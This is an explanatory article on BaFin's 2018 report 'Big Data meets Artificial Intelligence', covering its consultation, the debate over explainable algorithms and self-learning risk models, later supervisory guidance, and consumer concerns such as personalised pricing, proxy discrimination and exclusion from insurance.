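# BaFin's 2018 report "Big Data meets Artificial Intelligence"

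## What is the report, and how was it made?

"Big Data meets Artificial Intelligence" is a study of about 200 pages on how large data sets and machine learning could affect banks, insurers, capital markets and their customers, and what financial supervisors might have to change in response. Germany's Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) published the German original, *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz*, on 15 June 2018 and an English version a month later. The report sets no rules. Most of it covers the technology and how markets might develop. The closing chapter raises open questions based on this material, and BaFin put them to industry, academics and other authorities in a public consultation.

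### Who wrote it, and why

BaFin supervises banks, insurers and securities firms in Germany. It is also responsible for protecting consumers as a group, rather than settling individual disputes. In an interview that accompanied the consultation, BaFin's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), its then president, Felix Hufeld, said BaFin commissioned the report because it had to understand how the use of data was changing before it could discuss rules. He said the companies it supervised could now store and analyse data in completely different ways, which would change how they provide financial services.

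Hufeld's statement in BaFin's official announcement, *Big Data und Artificial Intelligence* (2018), suggests a second reason. He thought it was already becoming obvious that the financial system could come to depend on data specialists outside the regulatory framework. The largest of these are the bigtechs, global technology companies that mostly fell outside financial supervision in 2018.

Three partners worked with BaFin on the study for several months. Partnerschaft Deutschland, a consultancy that belongs to public bodies and works only for them, helped set up and run the project. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), an applied research institute, was in charge of the technical side. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a strategy consultancy, contributed knowledge of markets and sectors. Hufeld said almost every area of BaFin also took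 part, including its experts in consumer protection, risk models and IT.

BCG worked on the market chapters while also advising the industry they describe. Gerold Grasshoff, who spoke for BCG in the interview, led its financial institutions practice in Germany and Austria. Nothing suggests that this advisory work biased the findings, though it may help explain their confident tone about what the technology could do. BaFin says the chapters describe how markets might develop if firms realised the technology's full potential, so they give an upper bound rather than a forecast of the likely course.

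BaFin first presented findings at its BaFin-Tech conference in Berlin on 10 April 2018. They took the form of six theses in a two-page paper with the same title as the later report, *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). The theses concern the race for financial data, opaque models, faster automation, the "transparent customer", consumer trust and the strain that rapid innovation puts on regulation, and BaFin drew a consequence for supervision from each. Their tone is sharper than the report's. According to the theses, companies from outside finance are already pushing into the market to satisfy their hunger for data. In the report, two months later, BaFin wrote only that bigtechs "could" step up their efforts to get payment data.

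### What BDAI means

BaFin treats big data and artificial intelligence as one phenomenon, which it abbreviates to BDAI. Big data means large volumes of data that arrive fast and in many forms, including text, images and speech. BaFin adds that the data's accuracy and potential value also matter to a supervisor. It uses a deliberately simple definition of artificial intelligence as the combination of big data, computing power and machine learning. In machine learning, an algorithm finds a pattern in example data and applies it to new data, whereas older software followed rules that people had written in advance. A bank looking for money laundering, for instance, would train a model on past cases and use it to classify new transactions. Big data and artificial intelligence belong together because machine learning depends on the amount and quality of the data.

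Banks had long used algorithms in their risk models, and the definition does not specify where older statistical models end and BDAI begins. BaFin keeps the definition on its topic page, *Big data, artificial intelligence and machine learning*, but acknowledges there that it provides no universally applicable way to distinguish these methods from others.

BaFin expected BDAI to spread because of a strong feedback loop between firms and consumers, supported by technology. Cheaper computing and storage, which firms can rent in the cloud, lower the cost of analysing data. Firms use the data to speed up their processes and tailor their products. Customers who like the result use more digital services, which produces new data that firms can use to improve their products again.

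Competition pushes in the same direction. BaFin's later article *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of a company that judges creditworthiness better than its rivals. The company can set a price closer to the real risk, and rivals that want to stay in the market have to adopt the new methods too.

Two European laws also affect the cycle. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD 2) increases the flow of data by letting other providers fetch account data from a bank if the customer agrees. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly limits that flow by requiring firms to settle questions such as the customer's explicit consent.

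The evidence for the cycle came mostly from outside finance. BaFin points out that seven of the ten companies with the highest market value at the end of 2017 had data-driven business models. Worldwide funding for fintechs (young technology firms in finance) with AI-related business models grew by about 60 percent between 2014 and 2016, to more than two billion dollars. The funding figures come from BCG's own database, and according to a footnote, the growth in 2015 was largely due to a single funding round of 880 million dollars for the data company Palantir.

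So data businesses were attracting money and gaining market value. It is less clear whether the loop was operating in banking or insurance, because BaFin itself said that firms there were only starting to use BDAI. BaFin said it was assuming that the loop would soon speed up. It also said that consumer attitudes could slow the loop, since surveys found European consumers critical of companies that make money from their personal data.

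### What the technology could do in 2018

The report's technical premise was that machine learning had succeeded only in very specific applications and that a general imitation of human intelligence was "not foreseeable". Specialists had to translate a business problem into a task for the algorithm, choose and prepare the data, and check the result. Fraunhofer IAIS supplied most of this technical assessment.

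BaFin illustrates this with card fraud. If someone uses a card in Frankfurt at noon and in Tokyo at one o'clock, the card is very probably a copy. That pattern would be extremely hard for an algorithm to discover in raw addresses and timestamps, but most methods can use it trivially once a person has added the implied travel speed as a variable.

Systems that answered questions in ordinary language could not yet handle complex "why" questions, or logical questions that required knowledge of the world. Software agents, programs that pursue goals and make decisions for a user, had beaten a Go champion and pilots in simulated air combat, but their use in day-to-day operations was still very limited.

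Hufeld used this premise in a March 2019 interview printed with BaFin's summary of the consultation, *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (2019). Hufeld argued that because general human-like AI was not foreseeable, people and machines would keep working together, and responsibility in financial supervision "will and must therefore" stay with humans. Only the prediction ("will") depends on the state of the technology, and more capable machines would, if anything, make the demand ("must") more pressing.

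By late 2026 the premise no longer described the technology. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put this length at around 50 minutes for the leading models of March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

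### From scenarios to guiding questions

The report first covers the technology, then has a chapter on what firms need in order to use it (good data, suitable IT and the trust of consumers). The long middle part discusses banks, insurers and capital markets in turn, with three use cases for each. One concerns the customer interface, where a business deals directly with customers, another concerns the core processes behind it, and the third concerns a new business model. The team drew on published literature, its own and other people's data, and conversations with market participants. It estimated the economic potential only qualitatively, which makes the estimates hard to check.

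The use cases cover how an application works, its opportunities and risks, and the issues it raises for supervisors. One is about hedge funds that let outside developers write investment algorithms using encrypted data. It raises the question of how a supervisor should deal with investment firms that select algorithms by their results without needing to know why they work.

In the closing chapter, BaFin sorts the effects of BDAI into three channels: new products, new processes, and the new providers and market structures that follow from them. For each effect, it asks whether supervisors or lawmakers need to react. It groups the results under three aims, which are financial stability and market supervision, the supervision of individual firms, and collective consumer protection. BaFin states the implications as guiding questions (*Leitfragen*) for national and international authorities to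 answer together, and does not propose rules at this point.

Data-driven innovation allows specialised providers to take over one step in producing a financial service. Existing law may not adequately cover some of these providers' business models, so BaFin's first guiding question is what such models can be seen now or expected soon. BaFin also asks whether the concept of systemic importance needs to change. A firm or structure is systemically important if its failure would endanger the financial system as a whole. If many banks came to rely on the same supplier of data or algorithms, that supplier might become systemically important without being a bank.

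The method finds gaps well but is weak at ranking them, because it describes what could happen without showing how likely it is. For example, a new provider could enter the market, grow quickly and become systemically important. BaFin left the ranking until after the consultation.

In a notice at the front of the report, BaFin calls it a "speculative study" meant to prompt an open discussion. The report's legal assessments do not describe BaFin's administrative practice, which is how it applies the law to the firms it supervises, so a bank could not treat them as an official reading of its duties. The report also did not commit BaFin to a new rule. The notice warns readers not to conclude that BaFin considers any particular technology or business model necessary.

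Still, some passages are positions rather than questions, especially those on management's responsibility and on black boxes, which are models whose users cannot tell how or why they reached a result. BaFin had already announced in its April theses that it would not accept a model presented as an inexplicable black box. Firms have reason to take such a public warning seriously, despite the disclaimer.

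### The consultation

BaFin opened the consultation on 16 July 2018. In its notice, *Consultation on BDAI report* (2018), BaFin asked for responses by 30 September and promised to evaluate them anonymously and in aggregate, without publishing them individually.

*Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), a form completed by the German fund association BVI, shows how the questionnaire worked. Respondents had to identify themselves and use the set format. They could skip topics, as BVI did with internal models that need BaFin's approval, and add points of their own. According to an introductory note, the questions do not imply that BDAI is inherently dangerous to financial stability or consumers.

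BaFin also changed the wording of one question between the report and the form. In the report, it asked whether supervisors should give more weight to growing pressure on competition and margins when they judge a firm's solvency. In the form, it asked how they should take that pressure into account and whether the existing tools were sufficient. Respondents considered the tools adequate, although some warned of more pressure on margins if bigtechs entered the market with free or cross-subsidised services.

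BaFin received 31 responses from industry associations, individual institutions, national and international authorities, and academics, and published a summary of them on 21 March 2019. It gave every response the same weight, whether it came from a single institution or an association, and acknowledged that it could not report representative majorities. "Most respondents" in the summary therefore means most of the 31, which is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. BaFin had not yet evaluated the statements or decided which of them should affect its practice.

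All the respondents welcomed the debate, but this is a weak endorsement because they were institutions and associations that had to sign their forms, and BaFin presumably supervised some of them. Most thought the existing framework, which is based on principles and does not single out particular technologies, was generally adequate, and they saw a risk in introducing detailed rules too early. Respondents disagreed on whether to widen the concept of systemic importance. They also wanted any changes to be coordinated internationally, and objected to comparisons between German financial firms and bigtechs in the handling of customer data.

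Hufeld promised no quick decisions. BaFin would rank the topics by urgency and significance and work more closely with industry, academics and other authorities. Some respondents had asked for specific requirements on documentation and explainability, but Hufeld wanted the industry to develop good practice first. BaFin would consider standards once it knew whether that practice worked.

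## Who answers for an automated decision, and must it be explainable?

BaFin expected that supervised firms would automate a growing range of work, from answering customers' questions to managing a bank's liquidity. It held that senior management remains responsible for the results and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine or a supplier. Raimund Röseler, then BaFin's executive director for banking supervision, wrote in an opinion piece in the report that banks can outsource a great deal but not responsibility.

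### Controls for processes that nobody watches

A board that answers for thousands of automated decisions still needs some way to control them. Under the "four eyes" principle, a second person checks what the first has done. At a press conference in May 2018, Röseler asked how supervisors should apply this principle when no human looks at a transaction.

BaFin treated appropriate documentation as a requirement and suggested two further controls. For especially risky applications, a firm could run an independent back-up system, so that a second algorithm checks the first, much as aircraft measure their speed with several independent systems. Supervisors could examine results as well as documentation, for example by setting a test scenario and evaluating what a firm's algorithm does in it. BaFin's guiding questions included whether a chatbot needs the same treatment as a liquidity model, and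 whether managers need extra qualifications.

The aviation comparison holds only if the systems fail independently. Two credit models trained on the same past loans can make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. According to BaFin's summary of the consultation, some respondents thought that cross-checking self-learning systems would generally require different learning methods and possibly different training data. There was also a proposal that firms appoint an algorithm officer, similar to a data protection officer, with the warning that this must not blur who is responsible. Another worry was that firms would lose expertise if they handed more work to regtechs (technology companies that help with regulatory tasks), leaving their boards responsible for work they understood less well.

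### The argument against black boxes

BaFin's position on explanations depends on the distinction between transparency and explainability in the report's technical chapter. Transparency means that someone can fully understand the behaviour of the whole system, while explainability means being able to show the main factors behind a single decision.

Full transparency often cannot be achieved because many models have to be complex. A neural network, for example, consists of many layers of simple calculations, and its inputs affect the output in highly nonlinear ways. Explainability is technically much easier to achieve than full transparency. New methods give at least some insight into very complex models and can show the reasons for their decisions. A firm therefore does not have to treat its model as a black box, and BaFin concluded that it would not accept a model presented as one.

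The summary at the front of the report is milder. There, BaFin criticizes only firms that regard a model merely as a black box. It also says that expert third parties, a narrower audience than customers, must be able to follow the decisions.

BaFin had practical reasons for wanting explanations. Hufeld said in the July 2018 interview published by BaFin that supervisors could only hope to detect errors early if they could track how a process reached its decisions. Developers can use explanations to find overfitting, where a model has learned accidental patterns in its training data. In money laundering cases, law enforcement agencies must be able to follow an algorithm's result before they can use it.

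The technical chapter is less categorical than the conclusion BaFin drew from it. According to that chapter, how to weigh comprehensibility against statistical quality is not a technical question, and people have to decide it case by case. BaFin left some room for this by asking how to set a minimum standard of explainability, perhaps graded by area of use.

### How TREPAN and LIME work

The report cites two techniques as evidence that firms can gain insight into how a complex model works. One of them, the 1996 algorithm TREPAN, aims at transparency. It fits a decision tree, a series of simple questions that lead to a result, to the original model's outputs. The tree should deviate from the model as little as possible while staying readable.

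LIME, a method published in 2016, aims to explain a model's individual decisions. It takes one case, generates similar cases by varying the inputs, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simpler model to these results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the original. The simpler model shows which inputs mattered for cases close to the original. This requires inputs that a person can interpret, so for a photograph LIME uses patches of adjacent pixels instead of single pixels.

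An invented credit model shows how much a correct explanation can leave out. Suppose a bank rates applicants on two scales from 0 to 1, where *a* is the share of their existing credit lines already in use and *b* is the irregularity of their income. The model estimates the risk of default as

0.02 + 0.10 × *a* × *b*

and the bank refuses credit if the risk is above 5 percent. Two applicants have used half of their credit lines, but one has a steady income and the other does not. In a simple model fitted closely around each of them, the weight of *a* is the rate at which the risk rises with *a*, which is 0.10 × *b*. The weight of *b* is 0.10 × *a*.

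| | Steady income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Risk of default | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Decision | Credit granted | Credit refused |
| Local weight of *a* | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Local weight of *b* | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both explanations are correct, and the refused applicant could act on theirs, since reducing *a* to one third would bring the risk down to 5 percent. But the weight of 0.09 does not apply to every applicant. For the applicant with the steady income, it would predict a risk of 7 percent if *a* rose to 1, and the bank would be expected to refuse, but the model gives 3 percent. Neither explanation alone shows that credit use matters a lot when income is irregular and hardly at all when it is steady.

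Imitating the whole model has a different weakness, because a rule that is easy to read can be inaccurate. For example, the rule "refuse if *a* is above 0.5 and *b* is above 0.6" never refuses anyone the model would accept, but it accepts an applicant with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, whose risk is 6.5 percent. If applicants were spread evenly over both scales, the rule and the model would give different decisions for about 14 percent of them. A tree with more branches would be more accurate but harder to read.

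BaFin's argument therefore supports demanding reasons in individual cases, which a refused customer or a credit officer needs. It gives less support to Hufeld's hope of finding errors in the model, because a supervisor would have to compare many explanations to find them. Some respondents recommended approximating complex models with simple ones, and said it was key to define how accurate the approximation must be.

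### Too strict or too lenient?

Some respondents thought BaFin was asking too much. They argued that it is difficult or impossible to trace in detail how an algorithm reaches a decision, especially in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They considered it unrealistic to check every decision and wanted supervisors to validate results instead, with firms providing evidence that their forecasts were good and their models stable. They also doubted the value of BaFin's test scenarios, because developers might fit their models to them. That risk is a good reason to vary the scenarios or keep them secret rather than abandon them.

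These respondents also feared being at a disadvantage to unsupervised companies such as bigtechs. Hufeld answered that a technology company offering regulated financial services would have to meet the same requirements as everyone else. The disadvantage could still arise if a bigtech sells scores or analyses to financial firms without offering a regulated service itself.

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) wanted much more control over algorithmic decision systems. In its September 2018 response to BaFin, it proposed licensing these systems and monitoring them continuously. It based the idea on automated investment services. Human advisers had discretion and left incomplete records, so supervisors could only check samples of their work. Software narrows that discretion, so vzbv argued that supervisors can and must check whether the decision process itself complies with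 the law. Firms would have to document every step of a decision to make this possible.

vzbv also had a different kind of black box in mind. It complained that many companies refuse to reveal how their systems reach decisions and cite trade secrets. LIME cannot help an outsider whom the company denies access to the model. vzbv therefore wanted a state-backed control system with the power to inspect the logic of a system, order changes and, if necessary, prohibit it. Confidential review procedures could protect legitimate secrets.

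Hufeld did not fully agree with either side. He called blind trust in technology dangerous and insisted that people must be able to intervene and switch automated processes off. He repeated to those who thought it unreasonable to require explainability that BaFin was not asking for full transparency, and he did not discuss licensing.

In April 2020, BaFin rejected general licensing of algorithms in *Does BaFin have a general approval process for algorithms?* (BaFin, 2020), arguing that reviewing them on a large scale was not feasible and, for most, hardly worthwhile. An algorithm that suits one purpose may give useless results for another, and its results also depend on the data. BaFin therefore examines the whole decision process, from data to result, when it sees a risk. It added that a general licence had no legal basis, could stifle innovation and would hold software to stricter standards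 than people doing comparable work.

The point about context is a strong objection to a one-time licence, but a weaker one to the continuous monitoring that vzbv also proposed, which could cover each new use of an algorithm. BaFin also acknowledged that firms had no general duty to report their algorithmic decision processes. BaFin could therefore miss a risky one until a complaint or an inspection revealed it.

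### What BaFin asked for instead

In June 2021, BaFin published principles for the use of algorithms in decision-making, which it described as preliminary ideas for minimum requirements that firms could already use as guidance. The principles turn several ideas from the 2018 report into working procedures. Under them, senior management is responsible for all significant business decisions, including those based on algorithms, and must have enough technical expertise to take on that responsibility.

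The principles also deal with Röseler's problem of the missing human eye. In one example, two compliance employees used to compare payments with sanctions lists independently, and a third stepped in if they disagreed. An algorithm now replaces one of the first two, and the third employee still handles the disagreements. For processes that normally run without people, BaFin suggests thresholds:

- At the first threshold, a person has to approve the result.
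- At the second, someone also has to check the input data for peculiarities such as outliers.
- At the last, the process stops until the firm has re-examined the model.

BaFin wanted this involvement to bring real benefits, so an employee who simply approves every result does not count.

None of the principles makes explainability a requirement in its own right. Firms have to ensure that others can reproduce their results, and document how they selected, trained and validated a model. They have to justify choosing a complex model by weighing the better predictions against the added complexity.

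A month later, BaFin moved further from its 2018 wording. In the consultation paper *Machine learning in risk models* (2021), BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, accepted that better predictions can justify a black box, depending on how important the model is and how the bank using it manages the risk. They warned, however, that good performance can hide problems, such as a correlation that exists only in the training data. This is also the main weakness of the proposal to judge models by their results alone.

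The two authorities were also more cautious about techniques such as LIME. They found these techniques highly promising, but pointed out that explanation methods are themselves models, with assumptions and weaknesses, and that many were still being tested. A bank has to decide whether to explain single cases or the whole model, how to select the cases, and how many it needs. The selection matters because, in the invented credit model, a sample of only applicants with steady incomes would make credit use look almost irrelevant.

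In the responses that BaFin and the Bundesbank published as *Machine learning in risk models* (2022), opinions on explanation methods ranged from the view that they solve the black box problem to the view that they offer no fundamental solution. Most respondents thought that only the final output had to be explainable, and that it was too early for supervisory standards.

BankingHub, a banking website, argued that neural networks can hardly meet BaFin's demand for traceability, and that BaFin therefore in effect limits how complex a firm's AI can be. The 2021 texts contain no fixed limit, but a firm that has to defend every increase in complexity may well choose a simpler model.

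### When a model changes itself

Licensing does exist for the internal models that banks and insurers may use to calculate how much capital they need. The supervisor must approve these models first, because a model that underestimates risk leaves a firm with too little capital to absorb its losses.

In 2018, BaFin knew of no approved models whose algorithms used BDAI. It expected BDAI to have only a limited effect on capital, partly because these models were already very advanced. International bank rules were also about to limit how far an internal model could lower a bank's capital requirement. BaFin asked whether some methods should be ruled out, and how much extra complexity a better prediction would justify.

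The hardest question was whether the adjustments a model makes as it keeps learning count as model changes. Firms must report changes to an approved model and sometimes need approval before making them, but routine maintenance requires neither. Some respondents in 2018 wanted adjustments triggered by the model itself to count as maintenance. Others saw no need for a new definition because, they said, the reporting duty already depended mainly on how a change affects the calculated risk, whatever the technology.

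In their 2021 paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank declined to give a general definition of a model change and used examples instead. Updating the probability distributions in a conventional model usually counts as maintenance, because the relationship between input and output stays basically the same. Adding a new risk factor counts as a change. In the invented credit model, re-estimating 0.10 as 0.11 would resemble maintenance, and adding the applicant's age would be a change.

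Retraining a neural network may or may not count as a model change, because it can alter the model's structure, for instance the number of layers. Many small updates can also produce a model that has little in common with the one the supervisor approved. The authorities therefore wanted to assess a firm's maintenance methods when they first approve a model, and to be able to follow later adjustments. Firms have to justify frequent retraining and check their models continuously instead of once a year.

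The 2022 responses suggest that the problem was still mostly hypothetical. Firms hardly used machine learning in approved models and mainly used it to support or challenge conventional ones. Insurers did not expect to retrain risk models more often. Respondents asked for a clearer definition of a model change and for faster approvals, and some proposed that training should never count as a change. That would leave the gradual drift unsupervised. BaFin's article *Machine learning in risk models* (2022) confirmed that both sides saw a need for further discussion about when a changed model requires new approval.

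### Generative AI

Generative AI makes some of these demands harder to meet. Law360 reported in 2024 that BaFin saw a risk that these models would be even less transparent, because their users have no information about the data behind them. A bank that licenses a language model can hardly document the choice of training data, which the 2021 principles require for models that a firm trains. The "main factors" behind a decision are also less clear when the output is a page of text instead of a credit score.

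BaFin's guidance of 18 December 2025, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, treats AI as a technology risk. It covers governance, development, testing, operation and decommissioning, and helps firms apply DORA, the EU's law on IT risks in finance. The law firm Jones Day, in *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), concluded that firms must fully include generative AI and language models in their existing rules for IT governance, testing and suppliers. According to the consultancy Advisori, in *BaFin update on AI & DORA* (2025), the board keeps overall responsibility even if it doesn't know how a model works.

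This approach suits rented language models, because a firm can test a system and plan for its failure even if it cannot explain each answer. It is less useful to a customer who wants to know the reason for a decision. In July 2026, BaFin gained new powers under a European regulation to monitor AI in banks and insurers, as dpa-AFX reported in *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen* (2026). These powers come with transparency duties, requirements for high-risk systems and fines, according to *Von Chatbots bis Kreditscoring* (2026).

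## What did it fear for consumers?

Customers of a data-driven bank or insurer also supply the data its products depend on. BaFin expected this to widen the gap in knowledge and power between customers and firms. Financial data reveal a person's income, spending, contracts and sometimes health, and few people can judge what a firm may later do with them. In an opinion piece in the report, Elisabeth Roegele, then BaFin's executive director for securities supervision, advised consumers to treat big data and artificial intelligence with healthy scepticism. She thought most of them underestimated what they were giving up by sharing their data.

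### Prices set by what a customer would pay

BaFin feared that firms could capture the consumer surplus, the difference between the most a customer would pay and the price actually paid. A firm that combines payment data with data on a person's preferences can estimate that maximum. Big data and AI also make it cheap to add individual features to a standard product, which makes prices harder to compare. BaFin thought capturing the surplus might appeal most to companies whose main business is outside finance, such as online retailers, because they could also use what they learned from financial data in their main business. It was most worried about people who urgently need a product, such as a loan, and have no real alternative.

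Supervisors expect insurers to charge more for a higher risk. But BaFin's guiding question was how supervisors and lawmakers should respond if firms could extract as much of the surplus as possible by raising prices when their costs were no higher.

Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and three customers would pay at most 40, 80 and 100 euros for it. A firm that has to set a single price earns the most at 80 euros, which excludes the first customer. A firm that knows each customer's limit can charge exactly that. In the last column, a rival sells to anyone for 50 euros, and the third customer never compares prices.

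| | Single price | Individual prices | Individual prices with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First customer (limit 40) | does not buy | pays 40 | pays 40 |
| Second customer (limit 80) | pays 80 | pays 80 | pays 50 |
| Third customer (limit 100) | pays 80 | pays 100 | pays 100 |
| Firm's revenue | 160 | 220 | 190 |
| Consumer surplus | 20 | 0 | 30 |

The second column shows what BaFin feared. The firm earns 60 euros more, and the consumer surplus disappears. Some respondents replied that customers with a low willingness to pay might gain new options. The first customer now gets the product, but pays exactly what it is worth to them and so gains no surplus. In its response to BaFin, the consumer federation vzbv doubted even this benefit, because nothing ensures that firms will offer poorer customers lower prices.

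According to BaFin's summary of the consultation, most respondents thought BDAI would not make it easier for firms to extract the surplus. They argued that competition for customers was fierce and that only a market failure, such as a monopoly or a price agreement, would let firms take all of it. The last column partly supports this, since the rival raises the total surplus above the single-price level, but all of it goes to the customer who compares. The third customer pays 20 euros more than under the single price, despite the competition. vzbv made the same qualification, noting the risk grows when customers are tied to a provider or seldom switch.

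The competition argument therefore depends on how well people can compare offers. Some respondents expected BDAI to help with this. vzbv pointed out that comparison websites look objective but usually show only offers their operators have selected, and that no financial rules covered how the sites ranked offers or chose default settings. It also expected services that gather a customer's account data to start recommending cheaper energy or insurance contracts, which could turn these services into a hidden sales channel.

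The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has since found that insurers raised home and motor premiums at renewal for customers who were unlikely to switch. It estimated that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. From January 2022, it banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. The Central Bank of Ireland found a similar pattern and banned repeated increases of this kind from July 2022. The European insurance authority, EIOPA, warned insurers throughout the EU against the practice in 2023.

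BaFin's summary listed long-standing customer relationships among the arguments against such pricing, but in Britain and Ireland loyal customers paid more. Insurers did not need a bigtech's data to do this, because they could already see from renewal records who tended to stay. The British and Irish findings don't establish that German insurers did the same. Respondents to the 2018 consultation told BaFin that firms were not widely using financial and behavioural data outside their core business.

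A few respondents wanted firms to disclose which data they use to set prices. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance partly meets this request by requiring firms to tell customers if automated decision-making has personalised the price. Member states had to apply the rules from June 2026. With this notice, the third customer would know to shop around, but not how much the others pay.

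### Discrimination without the banned attribute

An algorithm can treat people differently because of an attribute it was never given. BaFin explained in December 2018 that a firm that knows nine characteristics of a customer may be able to infer a tenth without asking for it. For example, changes in someone's payments may point to a pregnancy or a separation. Customers who are treated worse as a result can't connect the outcome with any data they gave, so they have little chance of contesting it.

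EU law bars insurers from using sex to set individual premiums, but deleting sex from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because a model can often infer it from occupation or other biographical details. A firm can discriminate this way unintentionally if its historical data contain differences between the sexes and using them improves the predictions.

BaFin asked which controls could help firms prevent discrimination. According to the report's technical chapter, developers can remove the problematic patterns from the data, build a restriction into the method, or correct the results afterwards. Each approach requires a mathematical definition of discrimination, and the chapter suggests one for insurance: men and women should receive positive decisions at the same rate.

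Respondents proposed a similar test, under which both groups are equally likely to get a contract on the same terms. BaFin's summary restates this as a rule that two people with the same risk-relevant features should pay the same price. The two rules can conflict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a policy, and the insurer accepts only the low-risk applicants, who are 60 of the women and 40 of the men. It treats equal risks equally, but women are more likely to get a policy. To accept 50 of each, it would have to refuse ten low-risk women and accept ten high-risk men. A supervisor therefore has to decide which kind of equality to enforce before an algorithm can check for it.

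Respondents argued that a firm cannot guarantee that an attribute doesn't influence a decision unless it collects that attribute. Some concluded that checking for illegal discrimination requires data on the very characteristic the model must not use. An insurer may record a customer's sex without using it to set the premium, but data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and health, which makes discrimination on those grounds harder to check. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addresses this problem by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

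It is also hard to tell a stand-in for a protected characteristic from a legitimate risk factor. The European Commission's 2011 guidelines on sex and insurance let insurers use a factor that correlates with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. For example, occupation affects the risk of becoming unable to work, so an insurer may use it even though it also reveals something about sex. Respondents to the consultation thought illegal discrimination was easier to prevent in insurance than elsewhere, because every characteristic has to be relevant to the risk. That requirement narrows the problem, but a relevant characteristic can still reveal much of the information that the law excludes.

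Some European firms used attributes such as sex directly, rather than through a proxy. In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, whose scoring method counted an applicant's sex and mother tongue. The applicant would have received credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues collected quotes, mainly from a comparison website, for drivers who differed in one attribute at a time. Birthplace and sex directly changed the prices, despite rules against using them. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos received a quote 1,000 euros higher than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. This method suits attributes that appear on the form, but it would be much harder to detect a model that inferred them from payment data.

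### Who still gets insurance and credit?

Even accurate and lawful risk assessment can exclude people. Suppose an insurer provides health cover to 100 people, 90 of whom cost it an average of 100 euros a year and ten an average of 1,100. If no insurer can tell the two groups apart, it can cover the total cost of 20,000 euros by charging everyone 200. A competitor that learns to identify the 90 can offer them cover for 110 euros. If they switch, the first insurer needs 1,100 euros from each of the ten who remain.

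Competition keeps premiums close to costs, so the old insurer can't go on charging everyone 200 euros. This is the opposite of the effect respondents relied on in their argument about prices. In its 2018 article, BaFin asked who would then carry the risks of people who could no longer afford insurance, and whether it would be the taxpayer.

The report's guiding question was how customers could keep access to affordable products when an algorithm screens them out. BaFin did not expect finer pricing in every line of insurance, because insurers may gain nothing from it where expected losses vary little between customers.

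Most respondents defended pricing by risk as the basic principle of private insurance. In their view, policyholders share the risk of random fluctuation, but those with higher expected costs pay more, and redistribution between risk groups belongs to social insurance. They added that finer pricing could counteract adverse selection, where people who know they have a high risk are the most eager to buy at an average price. In the example, adverse selection would occur if the ten knew their own risk and the insurer did not.

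This is a good argument against requiring a single price for everyone, but it doesn't help the ten. Other respondents feared that extreme segmentation would undermine insurance itself, and some proposed guaranteed basic cover, modelled on the right to a basic payment account. Their list included health, long-term care, personal liability, occupational disability and motor liability insurance. German law already requires insurers to accept most applicants for motor liability cover, and private health insurers have to offer a basic tariff. The proposal would therefore make the most difference in occupational disability insurance, where an earlier illness can make cover expensive or impossible to get.

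vzbv wanted limits on how finely firms may differentiate between customers, with a public debate on where to set them. It was particularly concerned about insurance whose price depends on the customer's behaviour, such as driving style. Besides the secrecy of the algorithms, it objected that third parties outside financial supervision usually calculated the scores. vzbv made the same complaint about credit scoring. It also criticised an exception in German data protection law that allows some fully automated decisions on insurance contracts.

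### Pressure to hand over data

Low-risk customers in the example have a reason to reveal their data because it saves them 90 euros. Once they do, an insurer can draw conclusions about the customers who don't. Some respondents to the consultation said that customers who disclose less of the relevant information have a different risk profile and get different terms as a result. Others warned that discounts for data could undermine people's right to decide how others use their personal information.

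BaFin saw this pressure as a threat to data sovereignty, a person's informed, effective and free control over who uses their data and for what. Consent is supposed to secure this control, but the report cites surveys that cast doubt on whether it does. Only 15 percent of Europeans felt they had complete control over the information they gave online, and 67 percent found privacy policies too long. People see a product's benefit at once, but the consequences of sharing data come later and may go unnoticed.

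The report and the 2018 article discuss several ways to give consumers more information about how their data is used and more control over it. A firm could add a one-page summary or a traffic-light rating to its privacy policy, and a central portal could let people change or withdraw permissions. BaFin also described a technical solution in which each piece of data carries a note on who may use it and for what purpose. The system would block any algorithm without permission and log every use.

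None of this gives people an alternative if they need the product. BaFin therefore asked whether supervisors should ensure that people can get conventional financial services, or ones that require little data, and how to define these services. It was unsure whether one such product on the market would be enough or whether every firm should offer one. These products would probably lack some features, but a deliberately unattractive version would not provide a real choice.

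Industry respondents objected that firms already gained a competitive advantage from contracts that needed little data, and that some used this in their advertising. They also said that a legal duty might preserve obsolete products nobody wanted, and that it would be hard to define "conventional". Respondents who favoured the idea suggested mandatory non-digital contracts or an official certificate for products that use little data.

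Price received little attention in the debate, although it determines whether a guarantee works. If firms may charge the full cost of covering customers who withhold their data, a low-data policy can exist and still be unaffordable. If they must charge less, customers who share their data subsidise those who don't, including some who are hiding a high risk. Guaranteeing only that the product is available doesn't resolve this conflict.

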